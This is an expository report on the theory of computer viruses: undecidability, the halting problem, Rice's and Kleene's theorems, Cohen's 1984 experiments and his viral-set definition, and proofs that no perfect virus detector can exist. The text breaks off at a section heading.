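# Formal definitions of computer viruses and the undecidability of detecting them

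## What does it mean for a question about programs to be undecidable?

In 1984, Fred Cohen defined a computer virus as a program that modifies other programs to include a possibly altered copy of itself. The program does not have to do any harm to count as a virus. Cohen also proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is a virus. Mathematicians call such a question undecidable. Related results cover worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine without attaching to another program. Cohen's result is also relevant to a newer worry, that an AI system might copy itself.

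"Undecidable" has an exact meaning in computability theory, but people often take it to mean more than it does. Alonzo Church, Kurt Gödel, Stephen Kleene, Emil Post and Alan Turing developed the theory in the 1930s and 1940s to find out which problems a mechanical procedure can solve. The proofs about viruses need only a small part of it.

### Programs are text

A program is a string of symbols, whether it is a page of Python code or a compiled file of zeros and ones. Other programs can therefore take it as input. An editor displays it, a compiler translates it, a backup tool copies it and an interpreter runs it. Bonfante, Kaczmarek and Marion (2006) do not distinguish programs from data in *On Abstract Computer Virology from a Recursion-theoretic Perspective*, because a virus may use either as its host.

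Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, made the idea precise before electronic computers existed. He modeled his machine on a person calculating on squared paper. A Turing machine has a tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol. It scans one square at a time and is always in one of finitely many states. The state and the scanned symbol determine what it writes or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state comes next. A finite table of these rules defines the machine. Turing's first example has four states and prints 0, 1, 0, 1 without end.

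He then wrote each table as a string of characters. Seven characters are enough to write any table, and replacing each character with a digit gives a whole number for each machine. One number for the 0, 1, 0, 1 machine starts 31332531173 and continues for a few dozen more digits.

Once a machine is written as a string, another machine can read it. Turing described a universal machine, U, which takes the description of any machine M and reproduces what M would do. In modern form U also takes an input x, and U(M, x) = M(x). If M runs forever on x, so does U. The textbook chapter *Universality and uncomputability* (2019), from *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science*, implements U as a short Python program that keeps M's tape in a list and repeatedly looks up and applies the rule for the current state and symbol. U can be much simpler than the machines it runs, and it can run its own description.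 Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, needs only three instructions for a universal machine (add one, subtract one, jump if a value is zero) and remarks that the processor in a microwave oven could simulate a supercomputer, given enough time and memory.

Nobody has found a mechanical model of computation that can compute a function Turing machines cannot. Register machines, flowcharts and the lambda calculus differ in form but compute exactly the same functions (Hofstra, 2007, *Recursion Theory*). The Church–Turing thesis is that these functions are all that any mechanical procedure can compute. It cannot be proved mathematically because it ties an informal notion to a formal one, but the evidence for it is strong. If it holds, "no computer that we could ever build" could compute a function that no Turing machine computes (*Turing Machines*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

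### Decidable, semi-decidable, undecidable

In this theory, a yes-or-no question covers a range of inputs. For example, "Is n a prime number?" has one instance for every n. A question is *decidable* if some algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every input, and *undecidable* if no algorithm does. Primality is decidable, and so is whether a formula of propositional logic is true under every assignment of truth values, because an algorithm can check every assignment with a truth table.

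Some undecidable questions are *semi-decidable*, which means that an algorithm can confirm every true yes but may never confirm a no. One example is whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in positive integers. An algorithm can try all combinations of positive integers in a systematic order. The search will find a solution if one exists, but otherwise it will go on forever without establishing that there is none. Hofstra calls this the "try and pray" strategy. Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1970 that no algorithm can decide the question for all such equations.

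If one algorithm could confirm every yes and another could confirm every no, then alternating between them, one step at a time, would decide the question. So when a question is semi-decidable but undecidable, no algorithm can confirm every no. Some questions are not even semi-decidable, such as whether a program stops on *every* input. Whether it stops on one given input is semi-decidable, since one can run it and wait.

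A question is decidable if there exists an algorithm that answers it correctly for every input, even if nobody can tell which algorithm that is. Strictly speaking, the question of whether the decimal expansion of π contains n sevens in a row is decidable, although Hofstra gives it as an unsettled case. If runs of sevens of every length occur, an algorithm that always answers yes is correct. Otherwise there is a longest run, and an algorithm that compares n with its length is correct. Any yes-or-no question about one fixed program text is decidable for the same reason, since either an algorithm that always answers yes or one that always answers no is correct. A question can therefore be undecidable only if it covers infinitely many inputs.

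### The halting problem

The standard example of an undecidable question is whether a given program, started on a given input, ever stops. Evans goes through two natural attempts at an algorithm, both of which fail. The first simulates the program for a million steps and answers no if it is still running, but some programs stop at step 1,000,001, and any other cut-off fails in the same way. The second checks whether the program returns to an earlier configuration, with the same state and memory contents, because it must then repeat itself forever. This detects some programs that never stop but misses others, such as a machine that keeps writing a 0 and moving right on an unlimited tape, never repeating a configuration.

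Two failed attempts prove nothing about the next one. The proof has to cover every conceivable algorithm at once, and it does so by turning the algorithm against itself. Suppose someone has written `halts(p, x)`, which always answers, and answers yes exactly when program p stops on input x. Then anyone can write this:

```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p) = yes:
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
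```

The program `contrary` takes the text of a program p and uses `halts` to check whether p would stop if given its own text. If p would stop, `contrary` loops forever, and if p would loop, `contrary` stops. Suppose `contrary` is given its own text. If it stops, `halts` must have returned no, which means that `contrary` does not stop. If it loops, `halts` must have returned yes, which means that `contrary` does stop. Both cases are contradictory. Every part of `contrary` except `halts` can clearly be written, so `halts` cannot exist.

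Logicians call this a diagonal argument, and a table shows why. Every program has a row, every program text has a column, and each cell records whether the row's program stops when run on the column's text. The entries for P₁ to P₃ are invented.

| | text of P₁ | text of P₂ | text of P₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | **stops** | loops | stops |
| P₂ | loops | **loops** | stops |
| P₃ | stops | stops | **stops** |
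| `contrary` | loops | stops | loops |

Each entry in the row for `contrary` is the opposite of the diagonal entry in the same column. The row therefore differs from P₁'s row in the first column, from P₂'s in the second, and so on. But the table has a row for every program, including `contrary`, and the entry where that row crosses the diagonal would have to be its own opposite.

The construction also works against testers that are not meant to be perfect. *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science* applies it to a crude tester that classifies a program as endless if its text contains the word "while" or "for". The recipe produces a program with a "while" loop, so the tester classifies it as endless. When the program gets that answer, it skips the loop and stops. For a cleverer tester, the same recipe would produce a different program that the tester gets wrong.

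Textbooks usually credit the theorem to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found that the halting problem does not appear in that paper. Turing's machines are designed to run forever, and he proved that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a given symbol. That problem is almost a restatement of the halting problem, so they accept the credit with a qualification. Kleene published the familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name in 1958. The computer scientist Christopher Strachey (1965) wrote in *The Computer Journal* that he had never seen a proof in print and had forgotten the details of one Turing once explained to him. He then gave his own version, whose program is three lines long. Boyer and Moore (1982), in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting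 Problem*, used a computer program to check every step of a proof.

### Rice's theorem

Whether a program stops is one of many undecidable questions about programs. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that every non-trivial property of what a program computes is undecidable. A property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and some do not. What a program computes is the output it gives for each input, including which inputs give no output. A property concerns what a program computes if any two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. For example, one program might double a natural number by multiplying by two, and another by adding two repeatedly in a loop. Both programs have the property of never returning less than their input, which concerns what they compute. Only the second contains a loop, so containing a loop is a property of how a program is written.

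The proof is a reduction, showing that a decider for the property would give a decider for halting. First, even whether a program stops on input 0 is undecidable. Given any program M and input x, one can write a new program that ignores its own input and runs M on x. This program stops on 0 exactly when M stops on x.

Suppose an algorithm D decides some non-trivial property. Let *Loop* be a program that never stops on any input, and assume that *Loop* lacks the property (if it has the property, the same argument works with yes and no exchanged). Some other program, *Good*, has the property. For any program N, we can write a program R that, on input x, runs N on 0, discards the result, and then runs *Good* on x. If N stops on 0, R computes exactly what *Good* computes, so it has the property. If N does not stop on 0, R never stops either, so it computes what *Loop* computes and lacks the property.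 D needs only the text of R, so without anyone running R, D's answer settles whether N stops on 0, which no algorithm can do for every N.

The theorem does not rule out checking a program's text. For example, the University of Waterloo's course notes *Undecidability* point out that one can decide whether a Turing machine has an even number of states. The theorem also does not cover every undecidable property. Röger (2024), in *Rice's Theorem*, gives the example of whether a machine passes through all its states on every input. Since another machine could compute the same function without doing this, the theorem does not apply, and the property's undecidability needs a separate proof.

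Reading a file is enough to decide whether it contains a certain sequence of bytes, but whether the program in it will ever perform a certain action is undecidable in general. If the program does perform the action, running it will eventually confirm this. A scanner that matches byte sequences checks only the program's text and relies on a correlation between that text and the program's behaviour.

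### How a program obtains its own text

In the halting proof somebody had to hand `contrary` its own text. A virus has no such helper, and neither do the programs in the proofs about viruses, so it matters that a program can produce its own text unaided. Here is one in Python, from the University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem*:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The program prints exactly those two lines and does nothing else. The first line stores a template for the whole program, with a gap marked `%r`. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result. The `\n` stands for a line break, and the doubled percent sign prints as a single one. The program uses the template twice, first as instructions for what to print and then as the material to print, so it can reproduce its code without opening its own file.

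Rice's theorem covers only properties of what a program computes, and printing its own text is not such a property. If we add a comment line to a two-line Python program that prints itself, Python ignores the comment. The longer program still prints the same two lines, so it computes the same thing, but it no longer prints its whole text. Whether a program is a virus also depends on how it relates to its own text, which is one reason the undecidability of virus detection needs a separate proof.

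Kleene's recursion theorem, published in 1938, extends the trick from printing to any computation whatever. Write $\varphi_p(x)$ for the output of program p on input x. The proof uses one tool, a routine S that specialises a program. Given a program p that expects two inputs, and a value a for the first of them, S(p, a) is the text of a new program with a built in, which expects only the second:

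$$\varphi_{S(p,a)}(x) = \varphi_p(a, x)$$

Producing that text is mechanical, much like filling in one field of a form in advance. The theorem then states that for every computable function g of two inputs there is a program e such that

$$\varphi_e(x) = g(e, x)$$

In words, whatever one wants to compute from a program's text and an input x, some program computes it from *its own* text and x. The proof, as Bonfante and colleagues set it out, takes a few lines. The function that sends y and x to g(S(y, y), x) is computable, since both g and S are, so some program p computes it. Specialise p to its own text, and call the result e = S(p, p). Then

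$$\varphi_e(x) = \varphi_{S(p,p)}(x) = \varphi_p(p, x) = g(S(p,p), x) = g(e, x)$$

The first and last steps use only the definition of e. The second applies the rule for S, and the third applies the definition of p. If g returns its first input, e is a self-printing program.

Many readers find the argument too short to be satisfying. Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, reports that students once asked Kleene how he had found it, and that he answered, perhaps as a joke, that he had "fiddled around" with the specialisation rule. In practice, a programmer may write "let *me* be my own text" as a line in any program, and the theorem guarantees that a working version exists, even in a language with no such command, a point stressed in a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare.

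The halting proof is shorter if a program can obtain its own text. The program runs `halts` on that text and then does the opposite of what `halts` predicts. Slides from Vassar College (2026) call such a program a "trickster". The proof that no program recognises every virus has the same structure.

### Two kinds of error, and what remains possible

A detector here is an algorithm that takes a program's text and always answers yes (it is a virus) or no. A *false positive* is a harmless program that it flags as a virus, and a *false negative* is a virus that it passes as harmless. If the question is undecidable, every detector makes at least one of these errors on some program. Evans observes that avoiding only one kind of error is easy, because a detector that always answers no has no false positives and one that always answers yes has no false negatives. Neither detector is useful, and commercial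 scanners trade one error rate against the other.

Patching cannot make a detector perfect. If a detector erred on only finitely many programs, its makers could perfect it by adding a list of those programs with the right answers. Since no perfect detector exists, every detector errs on infinitely many programs. An algorithm can avoid all errors only if it doesn't have to answer every time, and may instead run forever without a verdict or report "don't know".

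Undecidability does not imply that any particular program is hard to judge. A program without loops or backward jumps always stops, and programmers routinely prove that their loops end. Some short programs are hard to judge, though. *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science* shows one of a few lines that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. It stops if and only if Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is false, so a perfect halting tester would settle the conjecture. Adding a deadline makes the halting question decidable, though answering it may be slow. *A Century of Controversy over the Foundations of Mathematics* suggests finding out whether a program stops within a year by running it for a year.

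An algorithm may even be right about nearly all programs. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) studies Turing machines whose tape has a left end and which break down if they try to move past it. The paper's algorithm simulates an n-state machine for at most n steps, and it has an answer if the machine stops or falls off the tape before repeating a state. The share of n-state machines for which it has an answer tends to 100 per cent as n grows. This is because a randomly chosen machine's moves left and right are like coin tosses as long as it keeps entering new states, and a random walk that starts at the edge of a one-way tape eventually steps over it, so nearly all machines fall off before they do anything of interest.

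Hamkins and Miasnikov acknowledge that their argument depends on that edge and fails if the tape is endless in both directions. In that case they can still show that about 13.5 per cent of machines contain no rule that leads to stopping, which anyone can check from the table. They also warn that the phrase "nearly all" can mislead. If every string of characters counts as a C++ program, nearly all programs fail to compile, so a tester that only looked for syntax errors would score close to 100 per cent. A detector's usefulness depends on how well it handles the programs that people actually write, including those written to evade it.

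## How did Fred Cohen define a computer virus?

Cohen was a graduate student at the University of Southern California when, on 3 November 1983, he thought of an experiment for a weekly computer security seminar. He would write a program that copied itself into other people's programs. According to Zandi (2014), in *Computer Virus*, the idea came to him while Leonard Adleman was telling a class about a malicious program on a shared computer at UCLA. Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, suggested the name "virus". Cohen presented the work at two security conferences in September 1984 and published a journal version in 1987. The first paper contains results from July and August 1984, although Kopriva (2024), in *Computer viruses are celebrating their 40th birthday (well, 54th, really)*, dates it to February of that year.

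Programs that copy themselves are older than Cohen's experiment. *From Idea to Reality* traces rigorous theory about self-reproducing machines, and the first software that reproduced itself, to the 1940s and 1950s. In 1980 a German student wrote a thesis on the subject, now available in English (Kraus, *On self-reproducing computer programs*). *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994) mentions viruses on Apple II computers from 1980 onwards, including Elk Cloner, which spread through bulletin boards in 1981. The name "virus" had also already appeared in fiction. Spafford found it in David Gerrold's novel *When Harlie Was One* (1972), and Kopriva traces it to 1970. Cohen added a definition, a set of measurements and the question of whether any defence could work in principle.

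### The experiments of 1983 and 1984

The first virus took eight hours of expert work to build on a shared VAX 11/750 computer running the Unix operating system. In *Experiments with Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) describes placing it at the start of a new program called vd, which displayed Unix file structures as graphics, and announcing vd on the system's bulletin board. Anyone who ran vd ran the virus first, which gave the virus that user's permissions.

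In each of five attacks, the attacker gained all rights on the system in under an hour. The fastest attack took less than five minutes, and the average was under 30 minutes. Even people who knew about the attack ended up with infected files. An infection took less than half a second, so nobody noticed the delay. Cohen had expected the attacks to succeed, but not so quickly. As a precaution, he limited the virus to reporting what it did and carried out every infection by hand, so an unattended virus might have been faster or slower.

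Later measurements suggest why the virus spread so quickly. In August 1984 Cohen got permission to record how users of a Unix system shared programs. A few users accounted for most of the sharing, and system administrators tended to try new programs as soon as someone announced them. On Unix, a virus that reaches the administrator's "root" account has access to everything.

The administrators of the first system responded by banning further security experiments. Cohen had prototypes ready for three other operating systems, but after months of negotiation he was refused permission to test them. In July 1984 he got two weeks on a Univac 1108 with a stricter security policy, the Bell–LaPadula model. Under this policy users may not read information above their own security level or write to a lower one, so secrets cannot flow downwards. Programs can still flow upwards, because a user with a high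 clearance may run a program written by someone with a low clearance. Cohen had never used an 1108, and his helper had not used one for five years. The virus made its first infection after 18 hours of connect time. After 26 hours he showed about ten people that it could spread from one user to another and from a lower security level to a higher one without exploiting a bug, since the policy permits both.

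| System | Time to write | Time per infection | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unix, in C | 8 hours | 0.5 seconds | 200 |
| Univac 1108 | 18 hours | 20 seconds | 260 |
| Unix command language | 15 minutes | 2 seconds | 7 |
| VMS command language | 30 minutes | 2 seconds | 9 |
| Basic | 4 hours | 10 seconds | 100 |

Only the first row has measured takeover times. The 1108 had no ordinary users during the test, and Cohen never got permission to try the last three viruses on systems in normal use. The experiments are good evidence that viruses were easy to write and needed no security hole, but much weaker evidence of how fast viruses would spread on computers in general.

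### The definition in words

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defines a virus as a program that can "infect" other programs by "modifying them to include ...".

The word *can* means that a program is a virus if it is able to infect others. A program that would do so only on a certain date, or only when given a certain input, is a virus even before it has infected anything.

The rest of the sentence defines *infect*. Because the modified program includes a copy of the virus, it can infect other programs too. If a virus gets into one of Alice's programs and Bob runs that program, the virus runs with Bob's permissions and can modify his files, although Bob never dealt with whoever wrote it. The virus can spread this way to everyone connected to the starting point by a chain of sharing, however long. Cohen called the ability to infect other programs the key property of a virus.

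The word *modifying* in Cohen's definition means that a virus must change an existing program. Spafford describes "companion viruses", which don't change any existing file. They create a new file with a name close to that of a real program, chosen so that the computer will normally run the new file first. The effect on the user is much the same, but Spafford doesn't count them as real viruses, and they don't fit Cohen's wording.

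*Possibly evolved* allows the copy to differ from the original, and Cohen set no limit on the difference. He constructed two versions of a virus that behave differently but are both viruses, so an evolved copy can differ in more than wording. He left open when a descendant has changed too much to count as a copy. The same difficulty arises in naming viruses found in practice. In *A framework for modelling trojans and computer virus infection*, Thimbleby, Anderson and Cairns ask whether the many strains of the Vienna virus are all the same virus.

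The definition does not mention harm, secrecy or the user's wishes. Cohen's sample virus has a routine for doing damage, but it would still be a virus without that routine.

### Compression, compilers and worms

Cohen tested the definition on a virus that would be useful. His compression virus looks for a program it has not yet infected, asks the user for permission, compresses the program to save disk space, and attaches itself to the front. When someone runs the infected program, the virus decompresses the original and starts it. Cohen cited studies indicating that this would save over 50 per cent of the space that programs occupy on an average system, though each program would take longer to start. Because the virus asks first, it is not a Trojan horse (a program that does something unwanted while pretending to be useful), but it is still a virus because it infects other programs. Spafford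 reports that most people in the field considered a "good virus" a contradiction in terms. The dispute is partly about the word, but a definition of "virus" that implies harm also has to specify what counts as harm, which depends on what the user wanted, and the program does not contain that information.

Compilers, which translate the source code that programmers write into programs a computer can run, are a harder case. A compiler is itself a program, and people often use its current version to compile the next one. Cohen concluded that a compiler which compiles a new version of itself "is in fact a virus", and called it a legitimate one. Such cases were one reason Spafford rejected Cohen's formal definition, which he said would also cover editors and ordinary file-transfer programs.

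Spafford's objection has merit, because a definition that covers standard tools gives little guidance on what to look for. But these tools differ from the viruses in Cohen's experiments in a way his wording ignores. A compiler produces its successor because a programmer gives it the successor's source code, and a copying tool copies itself only if someone points it at its own file, whereas a virus supplies its own text. A narrower definition could require the program to supply the text itself, which would exclude ordinary compilers. It would still cover a compiler that Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described in 1984. When that compiler compiles the login program, it adds a secret entrance. It also recognises new versions of itself and adds its own hidden code to them, even though the source code it receives contains no such code.

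Cohen did not count worms as viruses, because they spread without modifying other programs. Researchers at Xerox had written programs that travelled from machine to machine over a network, and Cohen called it a common misconception to regard these as viruses. Spafford makes the same distinction, but Thimbleby and colleagues treat worms and viruses alike. Cohen's formal definition, however, makes the distinction hard to maintain.

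### Viral sets

The formal definition appears in Cohen's doctoral thesis and in a 1989 paper, *Computational Aspects of Computer Viruses*. It models the computer as a Turing machine and the program as a string of symbols on the machine's tape. The tape's squares are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on from left to right.

A definition of a single virus would run into the problem of the evolved copy: a virus is something that produces a virus, which is circular. Cohen avoided the circle by defining a whole set of strings at once. Take a machine M and a non-empty set V of finite strings. In the notation of van Zelst (2008), in *Modeling Computer Viruses*, a master's thesis from Amsterdam, V is a viral set for M if the following holds for every string v in V, every run of the machine and every time n₁. Suppose that at time n₁

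1. M is in the state in which it started, and
2. the head is on the first symbol of v, which begins at square p₁.

Then there must be a string v′ in V, a square q and a later time n₂ such that

3. at time n₂ the string v′ is on the tape, beginning at q,
4. v′ does not overlap the place where v stood, so that q ≥ p₁ + |v| or p₁ ≥ q + |v′|, where |v| is the length of v, and
5. at some time n₃ between n₁ and n₂, the head was on the part of the tape where v′ stands.

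Conditions 1 and 2 correspond to running the program. The string v′ is the copy, possibly evolved, and may equal v or be any other member of V. Because v′ belongs to V, the same requirement applies to it. Condition 4 requires v′ to be in a different place from v, so a program cannot count as its own copy. Condition 5 excludes a string that was on the tape all along in a place the machine never visited.

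A string is a *virus for M* if it belongs to some viral set for M.

### A machine with two states

A very small machine, A, illustrates the definition. It starts on square 0 of a tape that holds a finite string of 0s and 1s followed by blanks. It moves right until it finds a blank, writes a 1 there and stops.

| State | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | right | start |
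| start | 1 | 1 | right | start |
| start | blank | 1 | none | stop |

If the tape holds a single 0, the run is short:

| Time | State | Head on square | Tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 0 | 0, blank |
| 1 | start | 1 | 0, blank |
| 2 | stop | 1 | 0, 1 |

The set {0} is not viral for A. At time 0 the machine is in its starting state with its head on a 0, so conditions 1 and 2 hold, but a second 0 never appears.

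The set {0, 1} is a viral set for A. For either v = 0 or v = 1, we can choose v′ = 1, q = 1, n₃ = 1 and n₂ = 2, and all the conditions hold. On longer tapes the head passes over every symbol while still in the starting state, so the conditions hold with each symbol as v and the new 1 at the end as v′. So 0 is a virus for A that evolves into 1, and {1} is a viral set by itself because 1 makes the machine write another 1.

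When A reads a longer string, such as 0110, from the starting state, A then writes a 1 beyond the string, so {0110, 1} is viral too. In the same way, every string of 0s and 1s is a virus for this machine, although the machine only adds a 1 to the end of its input.

Van Zelst compares A with a machine B, which writes a 0 on the first blank square and then changes it to a 1. For every input, A and B leave the same string on the tape. But {0} is a viral set for B, even though the extra 0 is overwritten, because condition 3 only requires v′ to be there at some moment. Two machines that compute the same function can therefore have different viral sets, so Rice's theorem does not settle questions about viral sets.

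### Theorems about viral sets

Cohen proved several results from this definition, most of them with short arguments.

If V and W are both viral sets for M, so is their union, because each string still has a successor in the set it came from. The same is true for any number of sets, so if a machine has any viruses, the union of all its viral sets is its largest viral set. This set contains exactly the strings that are viruses for that machine.

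Every finite string is a virus for some machine. Given a string v, we can build a machine whose table of rules contains v. If the tape begins with v, the machine moves past it, writes v again and stops without returning to its starting state, so {v} is a viral set for that machine. For example, the text of a poem, encoded as symbols, is a virus for a machine built to copy that poem.

For some machines, such as A, every string is a virus, while for others no string is. For example, a machine that overwrites the symbol on its first square and then stops never visits any other square, so it can't write a copy anywhere.

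Together these results mean that being a virus is a relation between a string and whatever interprets it, so the question "Is this file a virus?" is incomplete unless it specifies the interpreter. Cohen had made the point informally in 1987, when he wrote that "information only has meaning in its interpretation". Spafford gives practical examples. A text file is harmless when programs only display it, but it can carry a virus for editors that execute commands in the files they open. Spreadsheets can also carry viruses. To show that a file is not a virus, one therefore has to consider every program that might interpret it. Van Zelst notes that the precise question behind the undecidability result is whether a program is a virus for a particular machine, where both the program and the machine are inputs.

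The formal definition also affects whether worms count as viruses. It requires a second string elsewhere on the tape, but not a host program for the first string to modify, so a program that only writes a copy of itself onto empty tape qualifies. In 1987 Cohen called it a mistake to think of worms as viruses. In 1992 he published a formal definition of worms, built on the one for viruses, that makes them a subclass of viruses whose copies the machine also runs. Both positions are defensible, but they use "virus" in different senses. This report uses the narrower sense from 1987, and uses "self-propagation" to cover both viruses and worms.

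### Objections to the model

Thimbleby and colleagues argue that a Turing machine is the wrong model for studying viruses. A virus infects *other* programs, and in their view a Turing machine has no other programs, because any programs interleaved on its tape all belong to one computation. A virus also has to enter a system from outside, while an ordinary Turing machine receives all its input at the start. Finally, when an infected program finishes, the virus is already in another program that somebody will run later, but the standard theory doesn't cover what happens after a machine stops.

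Thimbleby and colleagues also point out that real computers are finite. Cohen replied, in remarks that van Zelst quotes, that this was "essentially true" but that what matters is whether it makes much difference, since a problem that is undecidable for Turing machines is too complex to solve on a real computer. He added that any theory leaves things out, and that how much it should leave out depends on its purpose. Van Zelst thinks this reply misses the point, because Thimbleby and colleagues were asking which properties of real computers a theory of viruses needs. They seem to have the better case on that question, since the model lacks a host program however large the computer's memory is.

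Van Zelst objects that Cohen did not make clear whether the starting state, head position and tape contents are fixed for each machine or may vary. Van Zelst finds three possible readings, none of which fits everything Cohen wrote. The example of machine A uses the most workable one, in which only the tape varies. Even then, the starting state has a peculiar role, because a string counts as a running program only if the machine reaches it in that state. The definition doesn't require a machine to return to its starting state, which could represent an operating system being ready for its next program. If a machine never returns to that state, only a string at the very beginning of the tape can be a virus.

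In his thesis, Cohen sketched a machine with users, files and access rights, which would have been closer to a real computer. He never wrote out its table of rules because he thought it was enough to know that such a table exists. Van Zelst disagrees because the exact table determines which strings are viruses, as machines A and B show.

Another objection is that the definition includes too much. Generalizing the machine A example, Van Zelst proves that if a machine never returns to its starting state and always lengthens its input by more than two symbols, then for every length n, the strings of up to n symbols form a viral set for that machine. A string of a hundred symbols then "evolves" into a single symbol, which hardly anyone would call a copy. Similarly, by the union theorem, two unrelated viruses that each make only exact copies of themselves together form one "set of evolving viruses".

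The definition also excludes any program whose copies eventually lose the ability to reproduce, even if they infect thousands of files first. If a program copies itself into others, but each copy has a slight defect and the tenth generation can no longer copy anything, then the tenth generation is not a virus. The ninth produces only non-viruses, so it is not a virus either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.

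Van Zelst concludes that Cohen's formal results "have no bearing on computer viruses" and that somebody should prove undecidability again from a more plausible definition. This is a harsh but understandable judgement on the 1989 theorem, because a theorem about viral sets tells us about real viruses only as far as viral sets resemble them, and machine A shows how loose the resemblance can be. The objection does not apply to Cohen's 1987 argument against a perfect detector, which needs only the verbal definition and a program that can run the detector on itself, not tapes or viral sets.

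## Why can no program recognise every virus?

Cohen (1984) first argued, in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, that a perfect virus detector is impossible. Like the halting proof, his argument describes a program that runs the supposed detector on its own text and then does the opposite of what the detector predicts. The argument takes one paragraph and a dozen lines of pseudocode, and the 1987 paper repeats it almost word for word.

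### The contradictory virus

Suppose that D is a perfect detector. Given any program's text, it answers yes if the program is a virus and no if it isn't. Cohen then describes a program called `contradictory-virus`. His version also has a trigger and a routine for doing damage, but the proof doesn't need them:

```
contradictory-virus:
    if D(text of contradictory-virus) = no:
        infect another program
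    continue with the host program
```

The second line runs D on the program's own text. The third stands for any routine that adds a copy of `contradictory-virus` to another program, and it runs only if D returns no. The last line starts the program that the virus is attached to, and we can assume that program is harmless.

If D answers yes, the program skips the infection, and it will do so on every later run because D always gives the same answer about the same text. The program therefore never infects anything, so it is not a virus, and D's answer is a false positive. If D answers no, the program infects another program with a copy that will behave in the same way, so it is a virus, and D's answer is a false negative. D is wrong in both cases. Since the argument uses no other property of D, it applies to every detector.

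It matters that Cohen's program tests its *own* text, whatever input it receives. In *How to Teach the Undecidability of Malware Detection Problem and Halting Problem*, Journault, Lafourcade and colleagues describe a classroom version of the proof for students who execute programs by hand on a paper slate. Their program Y takes any program's text as input and runs the detector on it, then stops if the answer is yes and infects the computer if the answer is no. The students then give Y its own text to show that either answer contradicts what Y does. This works only if the question is whether a program infects on one particular input. By Cohen's definition, a program is a virus if it *can* infect, and Y can, because it infects the computer whenever its input is a harmless program. A detector that answers yes about Y is therefore right, even though Y does nothing when given its own text. Cohen's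 program avoids this problem because its behaviour towards other programs depends only on D's answer about its own text.

### What the proof assumes

The first assumption is that D always returns an answer. If D ran forever on this text, the program would never get past its second line, so it would infect nothing and D would not have given a wrong answer.

The program must also be able to run D and obtain its own text. D is an algorithm, so a programmer can include its code in a larger program, at least if memory is unlimited. Kleene's recursion theorem shows that a program can be written to obtain its own text. Thimbleby and colleagues point out a problem with Cohen's notation. In a language such as Pascal, the computer evaluates a function's argument before it calls the function. If the argument were the program itself, the computer would start `contradictory-virus` again before D began,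 and would repeat this forever. D therefore has to receive the program's text as data.

Another assumption is that running D does not infect anything. *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, by Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, credits Franz Steinparz with noticing this in 1991. If D is a virus, `contradictory-virus` spreads an infection just by running D, so D can correctly answer yes. Selçuk and colleagues call this a minor flaw, and it is easy to repair. `contradictory-virus` can run D on a temporary copy of the file system and then delete the copy, which removes D's infections without changing its answers.

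Thimbleby and colleagues object more broadly that the proof never uses the infection routine. One could replace the routine with `x := 0`, change the detector's task to match, and keep the rest of the argument. They conclude that Cohen proved a standard result about program equality and nothing specific to viruses. The argument is indeed general, and works equally well for programs that delete files or send email. But this doesn't weaken the conclusion about viruses, provided that the machine can run both programs that infect others and programs that don't.

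Whether programs can infect others, or avoid doing so, depends on the machine, and the proof does not establish it. On a pocket calculator with fixed software, no program can change another, so there are no viruses and a detector that never reports one is always right. Bergstra and Ponse (2004), in *A Bypass of Cohen’s Impossibility Result*, mention the opposite extreme, where all code is malicious and a detector that always reports a virus is never wrong. Ordinary computers are at neither extreme, since Cohen's experiments had shown that infection was possible on them, and many of their programs infect nothing.

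### A secret detector and a second proof

An antivirus company might hope to escape the argument by keeping its detector secret, since a virus writer needs access to a detector to build a virus around it. Secrecy may well help in practice. Cohen expected detectors that use a threshold for suspicious activity to work less well once attackers knew the threshold.

The theorem, however, is about whether D makes errors, not whether anyone can exploit them. D's code is a finite text, so `contradictory-virus` with D built in is too. That program exists even if nobody has written it, just as there are 10,000-digit primes that nobody has computed, and D's answer about it is wrong.

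A second proof doesn't require the program to call the detector at all. Selçuk and colleagues credit Cohen's 1989 paper with a proof of this kind, which derives the result from the halting problem. Evans gives a simple version. Take any program P and build a longer one:

```
run P
infect another program
```

Suppose that P itself infects nothing. The longer program runs P first and goes on to infect another program only if P stops. It is therefore a virus exactly when P stops, so a perfect detector would solve the halting problem. The infection routine has to copy the whole longer program, including P, because a virus must spread itself. The recursion theorem guarantees that a program can copy itself in this way.

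The argument needs a correction if P is itself a virus that never stops. The longer program would then be a virus although P does not stop, so a correct yes from the detector would give the wrong answer about halting. Evans solves this by first changing P so that it writes only to a "shadow" file system, which the computer destroys when P finishes. The change does not affect whether P stops, but it prevents P from infecting real files. The halting test is then

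$$\text{halts}(P) = D(\text{run shadowed } P\text{, then infect}).$$

The "not" in front of D in Evans's printed formula is a mistake, because the longer program is a virus when P stops.

P can be an ordinary program. If it searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the longer program is a virus if and only if the conjecture is false. P could also search for a solution to some polynomial equation in positive integers, and by Matiyasevich's theorem no algorithm can decide which of these searches will end. Every detector, secret or not, therefore misjudges at least one program that is just such a search followed by an infection routine. None of these programs has to include or call a detector. Unlike with Cohen's first argument, though, we can't tell from this one which program the detector misjudges.

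### Why Rice's theorem is not enough

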